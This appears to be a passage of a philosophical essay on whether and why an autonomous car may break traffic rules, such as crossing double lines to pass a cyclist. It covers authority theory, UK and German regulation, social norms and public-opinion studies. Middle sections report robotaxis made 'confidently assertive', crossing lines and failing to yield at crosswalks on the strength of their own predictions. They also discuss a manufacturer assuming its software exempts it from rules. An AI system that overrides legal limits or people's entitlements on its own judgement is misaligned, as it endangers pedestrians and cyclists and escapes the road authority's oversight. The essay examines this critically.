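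Better software does not by itself weaken the reason to follow traffic rules that coordinate drivers. A car that judged every gap perfectly would still have to keep left in Britain because other drivers keep left. But if the software could establish that the opposite lane would stay empty until the car had passed a cyclist, there would be no oncoming driver to coordinate with.

### Rules that judge better than drivers

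Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006) revises and defends, deals better with the empty lane. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons for themselves.

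Suppose drivers on a winding road ignore the no-overtaking lines, judge a thousand gaps to be safe, and are wrong about five. By obeying the lines, they would have avoided those five mistakes but waited needlessly 995 times. If five near head-on collisions are worse than 995 short delays, the drivers do better by obeying, even though overtaking would usually have been safe. They cannot obey only when a gap is unsafe, because they would have to identify those gaps with the same judgement that led to the five mistakes.

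If a car's software is wrong about one gap in a million, obeying the lines would delay the car almost a million times for each mistake avoided. By Raz's test, the lines might then have no authority over the car in this matter. Raz accepted that authority can vary with expertise, so an expert pharmacologist may not have to defer to the government about the safety of drugs.

Some software seems to drive more safely than people. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than with human drivers. But these figures are for driving as a whole, so they are weak evidence of how well the cars would judge gaps where overtaking is illegal.

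Skill at judging gaps may also not be enough. The road authority may have drawn the lines because of a concealed farm entrance or a record of crashes, and a car that measures distances superbly could have no information about either. Someone independent would also need to confirm that the software was as good as its manufacturer believed. Raz's second condition limits authority to matters in which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, and so leaves people free to choose, say, whom to marry. This condition does not exempt the car, because driving software has no comparable interest in deciding for itself.

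If independent tests showed that the software was better in every relevant respect, Raz's account would favour an exception for it. A road authority could write that exception into the rules, but it is less clear that a manufacturer may assume one.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Stephen Darwall argues that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. A driver might reach work sooner and more safely by always obeying a navigation app, but this would not give the app a right to command anyone. If authority requires standing to make demands and hold people to account, the road authority has that standing because it acts for everyone who uses the road. A manufacturer does not gain the same standing, or become exempt from the road authority's demands, by building a car that detects safe gaps in traffic more accurately.

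### Rules that change the facts

In Enoch's own explanation, someone without any special authority can give others a reason to act by changing the facts, which triggers a reason they already had. When a grocer raises the price of milk, customers gain a reason to buy less of it, but only because they already had a reason to save money. Similarly, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb gives a driver a reason to stop, because the driver already had a reason to stop if anyone began to cross.

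Laws can trigger reasons in many ways, and Enoch sees no need for a single explanation that fits them all. Drivers who cross double yellow lines risk a penalty, so the lines trigger the general reason to avoid penalties. The lines also lead oncoming drivers to expect a clear lane, and people have a reason not to frustrate such expectations. If a fair procedure produced the rule, fairness may require each driver to follow it. Drivers can also simply learn from the lines about a danger that was already there.

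These reasons apply differently when the driver is a machine. The information is less useful if the car's sensors can detect what is beyond the bend. The penalty remains, but it falls on a company instead of a person at the wheel. The oncoming driver's expectation matters as long as there may be an oncoming driver. Fairness is the least affected, because a manufacturer that exempts its own cars, however good its software is, does something it would not want every other manufacturer to do.

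A police officer's orders give reasons in a more personal way. An officer who waves a car across the lines intends to give the driver a reason to cross, and intends the driver to recognize that intention and act on it. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving and treats it as a special kind of triggering. He leaves open whether ordinary legislation, with its many authors and impersonal procedures, can give reasons like this.

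If traffic rules only trigger reasons that existed before them, the law may seem to come second. Gur replies that the legal requirement to stay behind the lines can itself be a reason, grounded in safety, coordination or fair play. This supports the ordinary practice of saying that the law gives reasons, but it doesn't show that the law comes first, because the requirement stops being a reason wherever obeying it serves none of these values. Anyone who holds that the lines bind the car even on a clear and empty road has to rely on fair procedure or on the standing of the road authority.

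### The duty of care

Refusing to cross the lines would be indefensible if the cyclist fell in front of the car. D'Amato and colleagues, who include Gerdes and engineers at Ford, argue that the law does not require this. They started from Ford's policy of always following the law and asked whether an automated vehicle could ever ethically break it. They concluded that the traffic code is only one part of the law. Court decisions and jury instructions add a general duty of care to other road users, and together these form a social contract that already covers exceptional situations.

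In the United States, for example, a driver can plead necessity. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Under Florida's jury instructions, the driver must have reasonably believed that there was a danger and must not have intentionally caused it. The danger must have been imminent and threatened significant harm to someone, the driver must have had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. A passenger being late for a meeting would not meet these conditions.

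D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into an order of priority for driving software:

1. The software must maintain its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, but only if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying would do greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
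3. Otherwise, it must obey every explicit rule. Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose a manoeuvre that helps people to get where they are going, provided that the risk is reasonable.

A planner can apply these principles by drawing three boundaries around the car. When another road user crosses the outermost boundary, the car may have to brake uncomfortably. The middle boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. The innermost boundary lies at the bodywork, or slightly outside it to allow for sensor errors. If the planner predicts that someone will cross this boundary, it treats a collision as imminent and may then consider paths that break a traffic rule, as long as the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the path.

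In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of a car on a road with double yellow lines, and braking alone would not prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the lines. If another car is coming, it must brake as hard as it can in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian. The exception does not apply to the slow cyclist, because the car can follow her indefinitely without a collision.

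Unlike the Munich planner, this kind of software never adds up risks across people. It doesn't need to estimate how badly each person would be hurt, which Gerdes thinks no car could calculate reliably in the moment. People who follow the rules would also know that a car will not steer into them to save someone else.

This view has a serious drawback when the harms are very unequal. Crossing the lines might save the pedestrian's life and only force the oncoming driver to pass uncomfortably close, without a collision. The principles still forbid it if the oncoming car would come within the middle boundary. D'Amato and colleagues recognize that too wide a boundary can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, so the outcomes depend heavily on where engineers draw it.

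A driver who caused a danger may be unable to plead necessity as a legal defence. D'Amato and colleagues still want a car that caused the danger to break the rule and avoid the injury, because that is the ethical outcome. This seems right, but it means that what the law excuses does not fully determine what the car should do. The duty of care also requires moral judgement, because it depends throughout on what is "reasonable". The legal view is distinctive here in giving judges and juries, rather than manufacturers, the last word on what is reasonable.

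### The standard in current law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorize a vehicle that can drive itself "safely" and "legally". It drives safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The transport secretary can therefore authorize a vehicle that may sometimes break traffic rules. But once it is authorized, a single infraction is enough to let the transport secretary vary, suspend or withdraw the authorization without the company's consent.

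These provisions were not yet in force in mid-June 2026. The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety overall. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026.

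The draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. This is higher than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that a higher standard might delay cars that would save lives. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because small early deployments would not produce enough data to test it. Examiners would look for careful and competent behaviour instead. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly compares automated lane-keeping systems with drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

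The first of the ten draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. Others concern vehicle control, hazards, road and weather conditions, and predictable behaviour. A car should improve safety for all without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and should interact safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services. It should operate only within the limits of its design. It should also suit the territory where it drives, and under this principle any data from human drivers should represent people who follow traffic rules. A developer therefore could not defend crossing the lines on the grounds that the car had learned it from local motorists.

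Software that judges gaps better than a person may easily exceed the safety standard, but under the draft it should also obey traffic law, however skilled it is. The draft does not rank its principles. If the cyclist falls, obeying the lines conflicts with minimizing harm, and the minister would have to decide which a good car should do.

The government explained that it left out the ability to drive without human monitoring because it regarded this as implicit in the other principles. It also left out cyber security, explainability, software updates and passengers' wellbeing because it thought other parts of the regulatory system could deal with them better. Leaving out explainability matters for a theory of reasons, because an examiner applying these principles could approve a car that stays behind the cyclist without finding out whether it responds to the lines, to her safety, or to some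 accidental feature of its training data.

A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems sets nearly the same standard, requiring them to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It also requires manufacturers to maintain a safety management system and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026, the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

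Germany has dealt more explicitly with conflicts. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) writes that the country took the worldwide lead with its Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. If it could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. A car behind a broken-down van that blocks the lane would therefore have to stop and ask, while a car behind a moving cyclist could lawfully continue at a slow speed.

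When a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule, there is no driver to fine. Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead.

### Vague and conflicting rules

All these provisions depend on a car being able to work out what traffic law requires. Prakken examined how hard this is in the Netherlands, where drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A general clause also forbids them to endanger or impede traffic. A car cannot avoid the problem of vague rules by driving cautiously. Police in California once stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone because it was holding up a long queue.

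Rules can also conflict. Dutch drivers must not block a junction, but they must obey a police officer who orders them to stop there. The traffic regulations settle this case by ranking an officer's signals above signs and rules. The legislation does not settle every conflict, however. In 2002, the Dutch Supreme Court had to rule that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way regardless of other priority rules.

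Another difficulty is that legislators wrote traffic rules for human drivers. Dutch drivers must give way to anyone who moves with difficulty and must not cut through a motorized funeral procession. People can recognize both at a glance, but in 2014 Google's car detected pedestrians only as column-shaped blurs. It could avoid hitting a police officer but could not have followed the officer's directions. Courts also expect drivers to have local knowledge. A Dutch court once remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam and that drivers have to anticipate them.

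Prakken nevertheless considers traffic law more precise than most law, because people need clear rules to coordinate at speed. Programmers can rewrite ranked rules as rules with explicit exceptions, such as "keep right, unless there is a traffic jam on a motorway or an officer directs otherwise". To handle vague terms, a car needs only a policy that keeps it within the law, not their full legal meaning. Government, industry and insurers could agree on such a policy in advance.

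The yellow light shows how this might work. Suppose that a standard treats stopping as reasonable if the car can do it by braking at no more than 3 m/s². With a reaction time t, a speed v and a braking rate a, the car needs a distance of:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, this distance is about 39 metres. The car stops if the line is further than that and otherwise drives on. It will sometimes stop where a court would have excused it for continuing, but it never has to decide what "reasonably" means while the light is changing.

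Researchers have tried something similar with overtaking. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a formal logic, simulated overtaking scenarios, and checked the system's answers against experts' interpretations of those scenarios. This supports Prakken's reply for one manoeuvre in one Australian state.

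Exceptions that nobody has foreseen are harder to specify. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* describes an automated car that comes to a branch sticking out into the road. A human driver would drift briefly over the double yellow line, but the car stops abruptly because the rule forbids crossing, and the drivers behind run into it. Courts can correct such a literal reading. A Texas court has held that leaving one's lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. But few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and in the United States each ruling binds only one state. Prakken likewise found Dutch decisions on liability too varied to give a car useful guidance as it drives.

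Somebody also has to choose the numerical thresholds for applying traffic law. Some traffic codes let drivers cross into the opposite lane to get past an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues would allow software to count a double-parked vehicle as one. They do not discuss whether a cyclist riding at 5 km/h is an obstruction. Britain's Highway Code allows a driver to cross a double white line to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if the way is clear. Where a code sets no threshold, a manufacturer that picks its own is making the kind of private decision about other people's safety that the legal view was meant to prevent.

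## The view that other people's expectations give reasons

People on the road constantly act on assumptions about one another. A cyclist rides in a straight line because she assumes the car behind will not squeeze past her, and a driver coming round a bend assumes nobody is on the wrong side of the road. On a third view, such assumptions give an autonomous vehicle reasons to act, including in the many situations no traffic code covers.

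People may expect a car to do something in the sense that they predict it will, or in the sense that they think it owes them this. In a city where no drivers stop at crossings, a pedestrian predicts that the next car will drive on but still thinks it ought to stop. A driver may predict that a bus will pull over to let a queue of traffic pass, but regard this as a favour.

### Conventions and social norms

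In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation. Almost everyone conforms to it, expects others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, though some other regularity would also have worked. Suppose that parked cars leave a gap wide enough for only one vehicle, and that drivers in a town let whoever reaches the gap first go first. A driver who ignores this meets another car head-on in the middle, so nobody gains by breaking the convention. The town could also have settled on letting uphill traffic go first.

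In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people prefer to follow on two conditions: they believe that enough others follow it, and they also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not. At rush hour, the same gap may have a long queue on each side. If the town has a norm of taking turns, a driver will stop after a few cars have gone through and let the other side go. Here a driver gains by breaking the rule, because staying close to the car in front is quicker. Drivers stop anyway because they believe that others take turns and would resent someone who did not.

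This difference affects what software can learn from recordings of traffic. Recordings show who goes first at the gap, which is most of what a car needs to know about a convention. But if half of the drivers refuse to take turns, the recordings don't show whether the town has no norm of taking turns or has one that people often break. To find out, developers would have to ask the residents, or at least notice which drivers honk.

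### How an expectation becomes a reason

An expectation gives someone a reason only if something else makes the expectation matter. A tailgater may expect the car in front to break the speed limit, but this does not count in favour of speeding.

One possibility is that expectations give reasons because surprising people causes crashes. If the driver behind predicts that a car will go through a green light, braking there for no visible reason may lead to a collision. This reason is based on safety and depends only on the prediction. It usually favours giving people time to adjust, which the car can often do without meeting their expectation. A car that is going to stay behind the cyclist can slow down early and smoothly, so that the driver following it has time to notice.

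People may also have relied on a practice. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who intentionally or negligently leads another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent that expectation from causing them significant loss. If a car slows and leaves room for a cyclist to move out around a parked van, she may commit herself to the manoeuvre. The car then has a reason not to close the space, and this reason is stronger than its original reason to leave it open. Reliance on a general practice gives similar reasons, if people were entitled to rely on it. For example, an oncoming driver is entitled to assume that cars will keep to their side of double yellow lines.

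Finally, ignoring a courtesy can be disrespectful even if nobody is endangered or delayed. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) that good manners are a way of directly acknowledging another person's dignity. Suppose the cyclist pulls into a lay-by to let the car pass, but the car wastes her gesture by stopping behind her and waiting. The car may have no attitude towards her, but a company that programs its cars to ignore such gestures has decided that the gestures do not matter.

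Some of these reasons weaken more than others when the practice is bad. Suppose that drivers in some district routinely cross the lines and pass cyclists with half a metre to spare. An autonomous car that does not pass may still surprise the driver behind, who expects it to and may be too close to stop. The car therefore has a reason to signal its intentions clearly, but hardly a reason to pass the cyclist in the same way. The driver behind was never entitled to rely on other people endangering the cyclist, so disappointing that driver wrongs nobody. Respect is not a reason to follow the practice either, because drivers who pass that closely show the cyclist too little respect.

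A bad practice can make a considerate act dangerous. Where drivers rarely stop for pedestrians, a car that stops on a road with two lanes in each direction may encourage someone to step out in front of a car in the next lane that does not stop. This does not make it right to drive past people waiting to cross, but it is a reason for the car to check the other lane before signalling that they can cross.

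### Cars that stop when people expect them to go

Human drivers and pedestrians use small signals to work out who will go first. According to the review of earlier research in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, pedestrians pay attention to a driver's eye contact, gestures and headlights, as well as the car's speed. A driverless car gives only some of these signals.

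For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while testing self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a typical example. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat shouts an apology through the window and tells them that the car is self-driving.

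The car failed this family in all three ways. It ignored their courtesy when they waved it on, then surprised them by moving off after an 11-second stop had given them good grounds to rely on it to wait. Neither the traffic code nor a general concern for safety obviously required it to drive on when they waved. The problem was that the family took the stop as a sign that the car would wait, but the software didn't treat it as one.

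This kind of study explains how an encounter goes wrong, but not how often, because the enthusiasts chose what to film and upload and the researchers chose which sequences to examine closely. The software has also changed since then, but more recent fieldwork has found similar hesitation. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes filming American four-way junctions, where drivers have to work out who arrived first. A self-driving car would stop and take a long time to decide, then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses in the same project, says that there is no "time-out mode" in human interaction. If people are making room for a bus, stopping to be safe creates a new problem for them, and the bus should take the opportunity quickly.

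Most people in these encounters never chose to deal with a robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, calls these bystanders "incidentally co-present persons". They can adapt by learning to wait longer or to stop waving, and a practice may then form around the robot's limitations. That would make the robot's behavior less surprising, but it would shift the work of coordination onto people who get nothing in return.

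### Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop

Making a car yield to everyone does not solve the problem, because pedestrians who learn that it always stops can step out whenever they like. On a busy street the car may then hardly move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a remedy from game theory. In the game of Chicken, two players approach each other and each hopes that the other will give way. Suppose that yielding costs a player d seconds, that a clash costs the equivalent of C seconds, and that the other player keeps going with probability p. In a simple version with one move, going costs p × C on average and yielding costs d, so the player should yield if:

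p > d / C

If yielding delays a pedestrian by one second and a collision counts as a loss of 100 seconds, the pedestrian should yield once the chance that the car will keep going exceeds 1%. If the car always yields, the pedestrian never has to. Soni and Fox used a version in which both sides repeatedly choose between fast and slow as they approach. Each becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks, but there is always a small probability that the car won't yield.

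They put this software in a small vehicle and asked 27 people to walk across its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle was limited to 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to walk in very small steps, and a person on board could cut the power. The experiment produced 572 data points at which the two were on course to collide. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model closely, but only on the assumption that they considered a clash about as bad as a three-second delay.

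Anyone would accept a delay of more than three seconds to avoid being run over. Soni and Fox suggest that the participants may have been avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision. The safety measures also matter, because the operator made three emergency stops and each time the participant admitted to testing the operator on purpose. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people adjust to what they predict a vehicle will do, but it provides little evidence of how they would behave near a car travelling at 30 km/h.

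Whether a car may use this strategy depends on the other kind of expectation. At a narrow gap where neither side has priority, a car that sometimes goes first is taking its turn. At a marked crossing, the pedestrian has the right of way. A car that sometimes refuses to yield there to seem less predictable is unfairly threatening people to make them give up that right, even if the threat would keep traffic moving.

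### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo has changed its cars in this direction, though nothing suggests that it uses the Chicken model. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that in one week in late 2024, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. The company told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Fowler replied that a prediction about him should not override a law that protects him. Waymo's defense relied on what it expected Fowler to do, while his complaint was about what the law entitled him to expect of its cars.

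For *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) interviewed people who had noticed a change in how the cars drive. One pedestrian said a car started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. A regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now found them as good as human drivers. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and said that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, he said, a human stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry would cross a double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

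Ludwick's defence contains two arguments. The first is that cars should not obstruct traffic, which is a reason grounded in law and in other people's time. The second is that a human would drive round the lorry, which is mainly evidence of what other drivers predict. A slow cyclist is a harder case than a lorry because she is moving and can be hurt. Local drivers may well cross the lines to pass her too, but she and anyone coming the other way have more at stake than the drivers in the queue.

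Waymo also says, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable. This is plausible for other drivers, who are used to assertive driving, but less clear for pedestrians. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crossing before the person in front of it had finished crossing. A pedestrian who sees a car creep forward may think the car has not detected them.

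These individual observations do not show whether assertive software is more dangerous. The available crash figures are favourable overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 35% lower in San Francisco. But crash figures leave out much of what matters on this view. They would not include Fowler or the family who jumped back onto the pavement. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists despite Waymo's good record on serious injuries.

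### Public opinion and the Moral Machine

The opinions people give in surveys are different from their expectations on the road. Someone may want cars to wait behind cyclists without relying on any particular car to do so. Public opinion is therefore a possible source of reasons separate from people's expectations.

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Each player saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could not stop, and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in nine respects, including number, age, sex, social status and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Players in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and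 young people over old. Players spared young characters about 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. This preference was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries.

Critics objected both to the game's design and to using its results. The players were volunteers, and young men were heavily overrepresented. Like the trolley cases, the dilemmas left out uncertainty, and they included details no car could detect, such as a person's profession. The game also forced players to choose whom to spare. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when they let participants choose to treat different kinds of people equally, most did so. If a preference disappears when people have another option, it is weak evidence of what they want from cars. The German ethics commission had already ruled out using age in such decisions, so a country could not have followed both the commission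 and the game's results.

Later researchers moved towards ordinary traffic. Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević argued in 2023 that trolley-like dilemmas leave out the driver's character and low-stakes everyday decisions. They proposed putting people in realistic virtual reality scenes and separately varying the driver's intentions, the act and its consequences. Researchers could then test, for example, whether people object to a driver crossing a yellow line when nobody is harmed, and whether it matters that the driver was merely impatient.

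### What the British workshops found

The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. They questioned an expert, discussed accident statistics, sorted scenarios and considered whether the law's "careful and competent" driver was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Before the workshops, 44.8% were not sure and 37.9% said yes, a share that rose to 72.6% afterwards.

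Information seems to have caused much of this shift. Participants accepted the benchmark only when they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, which the organizers explained with a graph. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and not representative. The study is better evidence of which considerations people raise than of how many people hold each opinion.

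Participants mostly described good driving as a set of behaviours and seldom mentioned casualty rates. Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" to the benchmark, citing letting people out at junctions. Others there warned against being so polite that it confuses people. Rural drivers wanted cars to understand hand signals and flashed headlights. The draft safety principles only partly cover these expectations about courtesy.

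Drivers and non-drivers disagreed on matters that bear on the car behind the cyclist. Rural drivers wanted automated vehicles to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to frustrate others by being too cautious. Rural non-drivers wanted them to follow the Highway Code strictly, or to break the law only to avoid an accident. In Leicester, no non-driver believed that most motorists were careful and competent, whereas most drivers in all three places did. Averaging these answers would hide that non-drivers wanted more restraint from the vehicles.

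Participants also cared about who judges the cars. In the survey after the workshops, 41.2% said they would most trust independent certification or audits, and 19.1% chose data on real-world safety. Many explicitly rejected letting manufacturers set or assess their own standards.

### Whether a majority preference is a reason

Suppose a well-designed survey found that 70% of people want cars to cross the lines to pass slow cyclists. One could treat this result as a reason to pass, as evidence of a reason, or as neither.

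It is hard to see how a preference reported in surveys could give an autonomous vehicle a reason to act simply because most people share it. Unlike legislators, survey respondents do not know that they are making a rule, and nobody can hold them to account for it. People's preferences about their own lives do give reasons. A cyclist's dislike of having a car close behind her is a reason for the car to drop back, and a passenger's wish to arrive on time is a reason for it to go faster. But a stranger's opinion that the cyclist should put up with more risk is not a reason for the car to follow her more closely.

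A majority preference can still be evidence of what people will predict, and so of what will surprise them. It may also be evidence of what is fair, if people are reasonably good at judging fairness. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if 101 people each have a 55% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. A large survey is therefore worse evidence than a single respondent when most people share a prejudice.

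Some preferences are evidence only of what people will buy. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* found that 3.7% of respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver, 36.8% would use one that was equally safe, and 56.5% one that was slightly safer. These figures matter to a company planning a taxi service, but they do not determine how much risk the service may impose on people who never use it.

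A deliberative process can give public opinion more weight. Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* describes a British project called Ethical Roads. The project proposes that communities deliberate about how vehicles should behave in their area and that regulators turn the results into goals for the software. The goals would then get some of their authority from the procedure that produced them, as traffic law does. Much would depend on who took part, since a meeting of drivers in Acle would probably lead to different goals than a meeting of non-drivers.

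### Habits that favour motorists

The most serious objection to relying on expectations is that local habits can be unsafe or unfair. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) reports that at junctions without traffic lights, drivers yielded to about 54% of pedestrians with pushchairs or small children, but to only 17–25% of people who were riding or pushing bicycles or using scooters. If automated vehicles copied this bias, cyclists would eventually expect it from them too.

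A bias in favour of driving may also affect what people think they owe one another. Ian Walker, Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis coined the term "motonormativity" in 2023 for the unconscious assumption that the harms of driving are normal and have to be accepted. They gave British adults pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were about cars. About 75% agreed that people should not smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17% agreed that people should not drive in such places. Tara Goddard replicated the study in the United States in 2024. People who do not drive also showed the bias, so consulting them would not entirely correct for it.

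One can dispute some of the comparisons, because driving is useful in ways that smoking is not. But usefulness does not explain why respondents were readier to blame the owner of property stolen from the street when that property was not a car.

Motonormativity may also affect how people judge the safety figures. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) welcomes the lower crash rate as better than nothing but calls being safer than humans "still an unlivable standard". Comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers uses the present number of deaths as the baseline, and many people accept that number only because they are used to it.

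Defenders of the view can reply that only expectations compatible with safety and fair treatment give the car a reason to comply. This excludes the expectation that a car will squeeze past a cyclist and the expectation that it will stop less often for people with bicycles. The reply is convincing, but it makes whether an expectation counts depend on safety and fairness, so expectations cannot be the ultimate source of reasons, as the view first suggested they were. People who disagree about fairness will also disagree about which expectations count, though the kind of public justification that Rawls described would narrow their disagreement.

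Expectations still matter where values and laws leave more than one option open. Many ways of driving are safe, fair and legal, and values alone do not determine who should go first at the gap or what a wave means. A town's habits settle these questions, much as a country's convention settles which side of the road to drive on. Habits matter less in the cyclist case, where the local habit of crossing the lines conflicts with what the cyclist and oncoming drivers are entitled to rely on. But if the cyclist pulls over and waves the car past within its own lane, the car should go.

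## The view that the vehicle should respond to the reasons of the people involved

On a fourth view, an autonomous vehicle should respond to the reasons of the people involved. In the cyclist case, these include the passenger, the cyclist, any oncoming driver and the road authority. Moral values, traffic law and expectations still matter, but they influence the car through people. Lawmakers influence it through the traffic code, designers through the software, passengers through the trips they choose, and other road users through their needs and actions. On this view, somebody must also remain responsible for the car's behaviour. Philosophers and engineers call both requirements together meaningful human control.

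### Origins in the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argued that such weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants as the laws of war require, and that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine is wrong in principle. They also feared a responsibility gap, in which a weapon commits what would be a war crime and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Campaigners responded that humans, not computers, should keep control of decisions to use lethal force.

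Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough to ensure such control. For example, a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack, but has too little information to control any of them in a morally important sense.

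Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their theory of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) what makes people responsible for ordinary actions. Fischer and Ravizza's answer does not depend on a special human power to act free of prior causes. This makes their theory easier to extend to machines, because delegating a decision to software need not by itself end human responsibility.

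Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible person has "guidance control", which requires two things of the process that leads to the action. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of situations, a person using it would recognize strong reasons and could act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this condition because they know they ought to go out to help a person in the street but are unable to leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fail this second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

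Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to people and machines together, treating a car's software as part of the process by which passengers, engineers and lawmakers act on the world. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

### Tracking

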